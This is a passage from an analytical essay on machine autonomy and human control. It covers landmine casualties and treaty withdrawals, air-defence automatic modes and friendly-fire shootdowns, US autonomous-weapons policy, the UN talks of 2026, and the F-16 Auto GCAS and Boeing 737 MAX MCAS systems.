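The International Campaign to Ban Landmines counts casualties each year in *Landmine Monitor*. The November 2026 edition recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026), from the Russian news outlet The Insider, reports that 1,955 of them died. Civilians made up 84% of the casualties whose status was known, and children made up half of the civilian casualties whose age was known. In 2024 there were 6,279 casualties, 90% of them civilians, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025).

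These totals overstate the harm from mines alone because they include people hurt by shells and bombs that were meant to explode when fired but didn't. The largest single category was improvised mines set off by the victim, with 1,530 casualties, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026). That is about 22% of the total.

Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines widely, had the most casualties, at 1,891. Syria came second with 1,602, up more than 50% from the year before. Casualties rose there partly because the civil war had mostly ended with the fall of the Assad government in December 2024, and people returned to their villages and began to farm while mines that no longer served any military purpose still worked.

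ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) calls landmines inherently indiscriminate because nobody can lay one to hit a specific person. The civilian share of casualties supports this, though it doesn't measure how many soldiers the mines killed during the fighting or kept from advancing.

### The withdrawals

For a quarter of a century no country left the Mine Ban Treaty. Then Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia or lie close to it, and they cited the "security situation in our region". The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had recommended leaving in March 2025, arguing that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons in defending NATO's eastern flank. Russia never joined the treaty and has mined Ukraine extensively.

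The military case for mines is that they cheaply close off ground without soldiers standing on it. In its earlier position paper, the ICRC (2021) listed this among the benefits that supporters claim for autonomous weapons in general, and compared it to the reason for laying minefields.

The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) quotes Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the campaign against landmines, as calling the withdrawals and the new production "dangerous steps backward". She said the governments wanted to show their people that they were doing something, and disputed the military case by asking how a mine could protect anyone against drones, which dominate the fighting in Ukraine.

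Minefields are no use against drones, but they can slow troops and vehicles, which the five governments also worry about crossing a border. Russian minefields badly slowed Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. The humanitarian objection is stronger, and it holds even if mines are militarily useful. Mines remain after the soldiers leave, and governments that expect to fight on their own territory would be leaving them to their own citizens.

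By late November 2026 Poland was moving to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from domestic manufacturers, and its officials had said it might export some to allies. Finland planned to start producing a million in 2028. Ukraine, still a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, had told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, which does not allow suspension. A member can leave on six months' notice, but one at war stays bound until the war ends. *Landmine Monitor* found that Ukraine was using and producing mines anyway, including some that were 3D-printed and some dropped from drones.

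Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined the treaty by then, bringing it to 162 members. The United States has never joined. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the new *Monitor*, which cites visual evidence that American forces may have scattered anti-vehicle mines from the air in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. The White House refused to comment.

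The withdrawals do not explain the casualties of 2025. The first took effect only in the last days of that year, and the two worst-affected countries, Myanmar and Syria, had never joined the treaty. Any harm from the withdrawals would come later, if the new mines are laid. The withdrawals show that a legal limit on a weapon can be easier to remove than the weapon itself. Poland needed six months to leave the treaty, while clearing a few million mines could take decades.

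### Does a mine decide anything?

One objection is that mines are no precedent for machine authority, because a pressure plate has no discretion. It responds to weight as a thermostat responds to cold, so the soldier who buried the mine made the only decision.

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention, in response to its sensors and a general profile of the target. The weapon may be crude and need not involve AI. Mines set off by their victims meet this definition, so the ICRC calls them "rudimentary autonomous weapons". In 2021 it had used a simpler test, whether a person chooses the specific target. Its paper that year also noted that mines had been described as crude autonomous weapons, citing a 2016 ICRC report and *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a study the ICRC published jointly with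 the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. But the ICRC also insists that a human always makes the decision to attack, so in its view a weapon can be autonomous without deciding anything.

Other specialists reserve the word "autonomous" for more complex systems. In a 2015 working paper for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz describe a common usage in which mines, like toasters and mechanical thermostats, are "automatic", while "autonomous" implies some self-direction. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover mines. There is a practical case for treating mines separately. They already have their own treaties, and a category that includes both tripwires and self-learning drones may be too broad to regulate, which matters to the states now discussing autonomous weapons at the UN.

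The objection is right that a mine does not deliberate. Moor's narrow sense of "decision" would cover a pressure plate, but it also covers a coin toss. The CAPTOR sea mine did a little more, since it classified what it detected, though by criteria that people had set in advance.

The objection is much weaker as an account of control. If the soldier made the decision, he made it without knowing whom he would kill. The ICRC treats activation as the start of the attack, and concludes that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, for as long as it remains active. A gunner on a warship might be able to do that for ten minutes in an empty sea, but nobody can do it for a mine that will last forty years. Naming the soldier as the decision-maker settles who should answer for the harm, at least where investigators can find out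 who laid the mine, but it doesn't mean he controls the mine.

Absolute autonomy does not require discretion. A contact mine has none, yet nobody can stop it once someone has stepped on it. Unlike a blockchain program that no one can change, a mine loses its power if people can find it and dig it up. It covers only a few square metres of ground, but lasts indefinitely unless it has an expiry mechanism.

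A minefield whose maps have disappeared comes closer to absolute autonomy than Perimeter did, though over a tiny area and only until someone clears it. This can happen without anyone intending it, as when an army plans to lift its mines after the war but then loses. A mine can also kill people whom the army had no right to kill. A soldier may lawfully shoot enemy fighters, but not the child who later finds his mine and takes it for a toy.

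## Air-defence weapons in automatic mode

An air-defence weapon in automatic mode, like a landmine, fires without human approval. A landmine's owners have usually left by the time it explodes, but the air-defence weapon's crew sits nearby and can switch it off. Navies and armies have used such weapons for more than forty years, and the weapons have shot down friendly aircraft. Unlike Perimeter, they therefore provide evidence of what happens when people supervise a machine that kills.

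### Why crews let the weapon fire

Air-defence weapons have an automatic mode because there is little time to react. A ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. The missile's distance at that point, in kilometres, is roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile flying at 5 metres, the distance is about 28 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in about 90 seconds. At 700 metres per second, it takes 40 seconds.

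In that time someone has to notice the missile, check that it isn't a friendly aircraft and give the order to fire, and the defending weapon has to reach its target. A gun used as the last line of defence, which can hit a missile only within about 1.5 kilometres, has just five seconds against the slower missile and two against the faster one. The problem is worse when several missiles arrive together, because a crew can deal with only so many at once.

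Waiting for a person to act can also be fatal. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship carried an automatic gun designed to shoot down incoming missiles, but the crew had not put it in automatic mode and it did not fire.

### How the work is divided

That gun was a Phalanx, a radar-guided weapon that the US Navy introduced in 1980. In automatic mode it searches for targets, tracks them, opens fire and checks whether it has destroyed them. It uses a crude test for threats, checking whether an object is approaching, whether its speed falls within set limits and whether it could hit the ship. It does not check for the coded radio reply by which military aircraft identify themselves as friendly. The crew can order the gun to hold fire or keep it in a manual mode, in which it finds targets but a person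 must fire.

Phalanx has little discretion, as its mistakes show. In February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips meant to confuse enemy radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, hitting the Missouri. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target, but the inquiry blamed an officer for giving the order to fire too early.

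Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, has a much wider scope. It links a powerful radar to missiles that can hit aircraft many miles away. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes its settings in his book *Army of None* (2018). Crews write rules in advance that specify which tracks count as threats, using features such as speed, altitude and direction. They then choose how much the system may do about those threats. In most settings a person has to order the launch, but in Auto-Special, Aegis fires by itself at anything that matches the rules. A key-operated switch can stop all firing.

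Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile, has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode the computer classifies a track and recommends an action, and an operator decides whether to launch. In automatic mode the battery launches unless an operator stops it, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The crew works in a cabin without windows and learns what is in the sky mainly from its screens and radio, so even an operator with plenty of time may have no independent way to check the computer's classification.

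In automatic mode, all three weapons have executive power but not absolute autonomy. A crew grants that power for a few hours or minutes and can withdraw it with a switch. But the crew often can't stop a particular shot, because crews use this mode when people would be too slow.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a British Tornado bomber was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery near the base classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, and the display showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery requested identification and received no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

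A person approved this launch. The British board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had followed the rules for self-defence. It identified several causes:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered missiles from around the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have.
- The crew had trained to recognise general threats, but not to spot false alarms.
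- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited what the crew knew about other aircraft nearby.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had time to use their veto but little reason to doubt the screen. The case is a fairly pure example of automation bias, although a crew that really was under attack would have died by waiting.

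On 2 April a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system was in automatic mode. According to Scharre, commanders had responded to the Tornado's loss by keeping launchers on standby, so that a battery could not fire until someone made them ready. When what seemed to be a ballistic missile appeared on the screens, headquarters ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready. The order was meant as preparation, but only the standby setting had been preventing a launch, so the system fired. There was no ballistic missile, and interference between neighbouring radars may have produced the false signal.

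Between the two accidents, an American F-16 pilot trusted an instrument warning that a radar had locked on to him. He fired at the radar, which was part of a Patriot system, and destroyed it. Nobody was hurt.

In January 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. On the friendly-fire incidents, it found that the identification equipment performed poorly, that batteries lacked a shared picture of the airspace, and that Patriot operated largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to make that possible.

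The board pointed out that Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles. With those proportions, even a classifier that mistook a friendly flight for a missile only once in 10,000 times would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. The same error rate would hardly matter if most of the objects in the sky were hostile. A setting that is sensible in one war can therefore be reckless in another, and only the people who choose it can know which kind of war they are fighting.

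### Iran Air 655

The Tornado shootdown gives reason to doubt that requiring a person to approve every shot is enough to prevent such mistakes, and the shootdown of Iran Air flight 655 gives a more serious one.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The ship's Aegis combat system was not firing automatically. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and radioed warnings, but got no answer. About seven minutes after take-off, Captain Will Rogers authorised the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on the airliner.

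Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's recollections with the data Aegis had recorded. Several crew members remembered the aircraft descending towards the ship and gaining speed, but the data showed it climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. The investigators attributed the discrepancy to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and unconsciously made the information fit that expectation.

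The system's measurements were correct, but the crew misread them. A rule telling Aegis to fire only at descending aircraft would have spared the airliner. But automatic fire would not necessarily have been safer, because a crew expecting an attack might have written a broader rule, and one based on distance and an unknown identity could still have destroyed the airliner. The equipment may also have contributed to the error. Its main displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out from successive altitude readings during combat.

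David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides that morning, later wrote that he had concluded the same aircraft was no threat. His ship wasn't fighting gunboats at the time, which may have made it easier to judge the aircraft correctly.

Human approval seems to be a safeguard only if the operator has time and a real possibility of deciding not to fire. The operator also needs some information that does not come from the machine's own classification, or at least a display that makes a mistake visible. The Patriot crew had about a minute and little independent information. The crew of the Vincennes had several minutes and better data, but the fight around them led them to misread it.

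Having a person make the decision didn't make it easier to determine who was responsible for the harm. The Navy disciplined nobody for the shootdown. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

### What American policy requires

The Pentagon first issued a general policy on such weapons in November 2012. The current published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is usually called Directive 3000.09. Like the ICRC, it defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks its own targets once activated. This includes weapons that an operator can override, so Phalanx in automatic mode is autonomous under this definition even though its crew can switch it off.

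A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole model of tank, so a drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain type in an area would be autonomous. Because the definition depends on intent, a homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures designed to ensure that it will find only the chosen target, even though it could hit something else.

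The central rule is that both kinds of weapon must be designed to allow the people in charge to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this requires people to be involved more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. The government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the circumstances. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee that a person will approve each attack. A captain who decides that an attack is likely and turns on automatic mode could satisfy it without seeing any of the targets.

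The directive is stricter about design. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request further instructions. Operators must be able to understand its controls, see which actions they must perform and which the system will perform, and deactivate it by a clear procedure. These requirements for operators address the confusion that led to Nathan White's death, in which an order to get ready amounted to an order to fire. But the directive accepts some accidents, explaining that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still completing the mission, not avoiding all risk by never firing.

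Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before the military fields them. Supervised weapons are exempt if they defend a crewed ship or base against equipment, such as incoming missiles, in attacks too fast or too large for people to handle alone. Weapons such as Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot fit that description. The exemption is reasonable as far as it goes, since the case for speed is strongest for these weapons. But weapons of this kind have killed friendly airmen, and without the senior review, those problems must be caught in the ordinary approval process. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for other weapons too.

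The Congressional Research Service says that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The 2023 revision of the policy did not change that. The trade publication Breaking Defense reported that the revision expanded the document from 15 pages to 24, mostly by adding ethical principles, clarifications and a new working group, and imposed no major new limits.

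A more important change may come from a memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The memorandum followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March, after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

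A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, worried that a rapid rewrite might shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. He asked what the Pentagon would do about the danger to American and allied forces. The 2003 shootdowns support his concern, because they resulted from faults in classification, training and displays that testing against realistic air traffic might have exposed. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The 2023 text remains the latest version whose terms are public.

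Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days and to notify lawmakers of waivers. The Pentagon must also submit an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. These requirements give lawmakers a chance to object, but they don't enable anyone to stop a weapon in use.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes a revised manual on choosing targets that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. According to the manual, AI could start actions while people monitor them, and the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true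 because the manual describes possible future systems. However, the official's assurance is only about AI, and a Phalanx can choose a target and fire at it without AI.

### Has a drone attacked people without an operator?

Air-defence weapons mostly fire at missiles and aircraft, and the crew that turned them on is nearby. A drone that searches for people far from its operator would have much more authority. The best-known claim that such a drone has already been used concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge and dives into its target.

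In March 2021 a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar the year before. The panel added that the autonomous systems had been programmed to attack without a data link to their operators. Newspapers soon reported that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time.

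The panel had not quite claimed that. Its sentence covers several weapons and does not specify which of them hit anyone. "Remotely engaged" suggests that an operator may have been involved in at least some of the attacks. The report identifies no death caused by a Kargu-2 and does not show that one was in autonomous mode when it struck. Zachary Kallenborn, an American drone specialist, soon pointed out that the report left both matters open, though he thought autonomous use quite possible. The chief executive of STM, which makes the drone, said that it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the company's own marketing had advertised autonomous functions. The evidence supports the drone's presence in Libya, and perhaps its ability to attack without an operator, but does not support the headline's claim.

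Later claims are more direct but hardly better proven. In June 2026 New Scientist reported a claim by a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry that ten AI-controlled drones had killed "a couple" of Russian soldiers two years earlier with no human oversight. A Ukrainian drone-maker said that there was no connection to the drone and no video, and that it would attack everything it found in a particular area. Nobody has independently confirmed the attack, and weapons makers have a reason to advertise their products. An allegation later in 2026 that a fully autonomous Russian weapon had killed three people in Ukraine also remains unproven. Al Jazeera reported in May 2026 that people were still controlling the robots used in the war.

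Such attacks would be hard to prove even if they were common. A drone leaves the same wreckage whether an operator or its software chose the target, and the army that launched it holds the records that could settle the matter. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that armed forces are adding autonomous functions to more of their systems, but that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack. Some drones have probably struck people without an operator choosing them, particularly where jamming cuts the radio link, though no public case yet meets a high standard of proof.

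If the Ukrainian account is accurate, those drones had less human control than a Patriot battery in automatic mode, because nobody could call them back after launch. The area their users had chosen and the drones' battery life would still have limited their authority, so they would have been closer to a minefield that lasts less than an hour than to a weapon whose power nobody could ever end.

### The UN talks of 2026

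Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty whose protocols also restrict mines. In September 2026 a group of government experts reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement but did not settle whether the agreement would be binding. The group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon resembled the Pentagon's. The group said control and human judgment are needed, but that people may exercise control indirectly and through measures taken before the weapon is used. A crew that sets the limits of an automatic mode in advance could meet that standard, and so could a person who programs a drone's search area.

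The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next, and finished early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Decisions need consensus among the treaty's 128 members, so any member could have blocked the proposal.

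They settled on two more years of work. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

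The Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. The treaty would probably let ships keep their automatic guns, since those are aimed at missiles. The restrictions would matter most for weapons like Patriot, which are aimed at equipment but can kill the people aboard an aircraft mistaken for a missile.

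## Flight software that overrules the pilot

Two American flight software systems have taken control from pilots who were sitting at the controls. One flies a fighter jet away from the ground when its pilot has passed out or lost track of where he is. The other repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing airliners, which crashed and killed 346 people. Pilots could override both systems, and they were better placed to do so than a Patriot crew in a windowless cabin, because a pilot can feel the aircraft move and usually see out.

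### The F-16's ground-collision system

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. A pilot may black out when a hard turn drains the blood from his brain, or watch a target so closely that he doesn't notice he is diving. *Auto GCAS*, a web page by the F-16's maker, Lockheed Martin, cites Air Force statistics in which such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

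Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which does not help if he is unconscious. The military news site SOFREP describes the old warnings as usually late and sometimes false. In 2014, the Air Force introduced a system on the F-16 that flies the aircraft itself, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It continuously compares the jet's predicted path with an onboard digital map of terrain heights. If the jet must recover immediately to avoid hitting the ground, the software takes over, rolls it upright and pulls it into a climb at about five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the danger has passed.

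The software is designed to act late, after an alert pilot who knows where he is would normally have pulled up, so it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying. Its designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to prevent collisions. A recovery starts automatically, but the pilot can cancel it with a paddle switch on the control stick. According to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, the system on the newer F-35A first prompts the pilot and takes control only if he does not respond. This resembles level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

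Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a training flight on which a student lost consciousness in a steep dive. His F-16 rolled upright, climbed and levelled off. Another pilot, O'Sullivan, saw it happen and couldn't tell whether the student or the software was flying until he watched the recording.

The official count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. The laboratory, which helped to develop the system, also claims that it can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this kind. The 98% figure is a developer's estimate, and the count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. The test record is good, however, with Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter organisation, reporting 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. A run that long is statistically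 compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 560, so the tests alone could not prove the system nearly perfect.

An unconscious pilot cannot use the override, and a disoriented one might use it and die. Moor's argument against insisting on a human override would apply here, but the Air Force kept the override. The override is easy to use when the software is wrong, because a conscious pilot knows the system exists, feels the jet roll and climb, and can stop the system with one switch.

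### What Boeing added to the 737

The second system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was meant to make the Boeing 737 MAX handle like earlier 737s. The fullest account is *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigators. Boeing found that the MAX's larger engines would probably make the controls feel lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, and certification rules did not allow that. A stall is a loss of lift that occurs when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Boeing also wanted pilots of the older model to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training.

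MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack was too high, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to lower the nose. MCAS had almost no discretion, because a formula based on angle of attack and speed set how far the stabiliser moved.

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, starting with the left when the aircraft was powered up and alternating on later flights. A reactor's shutdown system, by contrast, acts only if two of its four channels register a breach.

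Boeing was able to use one sensor because it had classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. Certification guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "hazardous" one only once in 10 million. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown 500,000 hours, or a million sensor-hours, with one failure. That rate is low enough for a major failure but ten times too high for a hazardous one. However, a rate based on one failure is very uncertain. All 737s over 17 years had 25 false stall warnings, mostly from these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours, which is close to the stricter limit. The rating may have mattered more because it let Boeing skip some analysis, since a hazardous rating would have required it to trace the effects of single failures much more rigorously.

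The rating also rested on tests of a weaker version of MCAS. The original design could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, out of a physical maximum of 4.2 in the nose-down direction. Its simulator tests of an unwanted activation had covered only the original limit. Boeing briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on the change but did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so KNKT thought the FAA's flight-control specialists might not have known about the higher limit.

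MCAS could also activate repeatedly. A pilot could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But five seconds after he released them, MCAS would lower the nose again if the sensor still showed a high angle. Boeing assumed that pilots would fully undo each movement before the next. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one. But if the pilots didn't undo the movements, two full activations were enough to push the stabiliser to its nose-down limit.

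On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column automatically interrupted any trim that was lowering the nose. MCAS had to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back, a pilot's most natural reaction, then no longer stopped the stabiliser.

Pilots did not know any of this. In March 2016 Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the flight manual and the list of differences from the older model, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS ran in the background, that crews would not normally encounter it, and that existing procedures covered a malfunction.

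A warning that the two sensors disagreed might still have helped, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20% of airlines had chosen. Boeing found the error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled a fix for 2020.

### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, MCAS activated 12 times before the captain stopped it by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. He had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, who had warned him that the aircraft was diving. After landing, the captain reported several faults but did not mention the false stall warning or that he had switched off the motor. The Jakarta mechanics treated the fault as an instrument problem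 and released the aircraft.

It took off again the next morning with 189 people aboard. These are the main events in KNKT's record, in local time.

At 6:20, as the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, the warning for an approaching stall. The warning was false and continued for most of the flight. The first officer pointed out that the two pilots' airspeed displays showed different speeds and asked whether the captain wanted to return to the airport, but got no answer.

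At 6:21 the altitude displays disagreed as well. The captain told the first officer to carry out the steps for unreliable airspeed that pilots are supposed to know by heart, but the first officer did not. He asked the controller for somewhere to hold and reported a "flight control problem".

At 6:22 the flaps finished retracting and the automatic trim, MCAS, lowered the nose for about ten seconds. The captain ordered the flaps out again and trimmed the nose up, but the aircraft lost about 600 feet. MCAS can't operate with the flaps out, so extending them stopped it, although he had no way of knowing why.

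MCAS was inactive for most of 6:23 and 6:24. The first officer searched the handbook for the airspeed checklist and said he couldn't find it. At 6:25 the flaps retracted again, with no discussion of it on the cockpit recording, and MCAS restarted as soon as they were fully in.

Over the next five minutes, the software activated 21 times. Each time, the captain trimmed the nose back up, usually for three to seven seconds, and he kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet while the first officer read the checklist for a different problem and answered the controller, who kept assigning new headings. At 6:28 the captain called to the cockpit an engineer who was travelling as a passenger.

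At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over, but did not explain how much trimming he had been doing. The table shows the next minute. Zero on the trim scale is fully nose-down, and the captain had mostly kept the trim above 5.

| Automatic nose-down trim began | Duration | Trim reading afterwards | First officer's nose-up trim before the next activation | Recorded pull on his control column |
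|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | 1 second | Not given |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 5 seconds | 65 lb |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 2 seconds | 82 lb |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 2 seconds | 93 lb |

The first officer was therefore pulling back very hard on the control column but trimming too little. At 6:31:33 he told the captain, who was talking to the controller, that the aircraft was flying down. The captain replied that it was OK. Thirteen seconds later the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. MCAS activated once more at 6:31:53. The flight recorder stopped a second later, and everyone aboard died.

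### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The following month, Boeing and regulators told operators about MCAS and how to counter it. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi, and its left sensor failed almost at once. According to SKYbrary's aviation safety article *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, as the stall warning began, the speed on the captain's display fell from 170 to 156 knots, and the bar that shows where to point the nose dropped to 10 degrees below the horizon. The first officer's display remained correct.

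Ethiopia's preliminary report, published the month after the crash, describes what followed. At 8:40 local time, about a minute and a half after take-off, MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds. The captain trimmed the nose up a little, and MCAS activated again. About 35 seconds after the first activation, the first officer called for the switches that cut power to the trim motor, and the captain agreed. The next MCAS command had no effect, so the switches had worked.

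But the stabiliser was still far out of position. With the motor off, the crew could move it only by turning a wheel by hand. The engines were still at take-off power, and the faster the aircraft flew, the greater the air load on the stabiliser and the harder the wheel was to turn. The first officer tried and said it wasn't working. At 8:43 the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, so someone had restored power to the motor. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS lowered the nose again. The aircraft crashed within half a minute, killing all 157 people aboard.

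### An override that pilots cannot use

A machine has a formal override if a control will stop it. The override is usable only if the people in charge can recognise that they need it and operate it in time, with the information and strength they have. Both MAX crews had a formal override in two adjacent switches between the seats, either of which would have disconnected the motor.

To use the switches, the Lion Air crew had to notice that the stabiliser was moving. A wheel in the cockpit turns noisily when it does, but the shaking control column may have drowned it out. They then had to recognise a "runaway stabiliser", the fault for which their procedures prescribed the switches. A typical runaway is continuous, but MCAS stopped whenever the captain trimmed, then started again five seconds later. The false sensor reading was also producing warnings about speed, altitude and control pressure,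 which pointed to other checklists. Even the crew that had survived the same fault the evening before needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work it out.

KNKT identified two other ways to recover. The pilots could have held the trim switches long enough to fully undo each MCAS movement, or they could have stopped using electric trim, since only their own inputs reset MCAS. The second option would have seemed absurd to anyone who did not know how the software worked. Short nose-up inputs must have felt like resistance, but they kept resetting MCAS, which allowed it to activate again.

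The Ethiopian crew did find the switches, but by then the switches could only stop the system, not undo what it had already done. The crew lost control in stages, and the switches were useful only in the earlier ones.

### The dispute over blame

Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within about three seconds. KNKT found that on the first MCAS activation, the Lion Air captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds but did not trim until about ten seconds had passed. He was reacting to how heavy the column felt rather than to the software, which he had never heard of. KNKT judged MCAS's design and certification inadequate. It also criticised the crew for coordinating poorly and not declaring an emergency, and noted that instructors had repeatedly recorded the first officer's difficulty handling aircraft.

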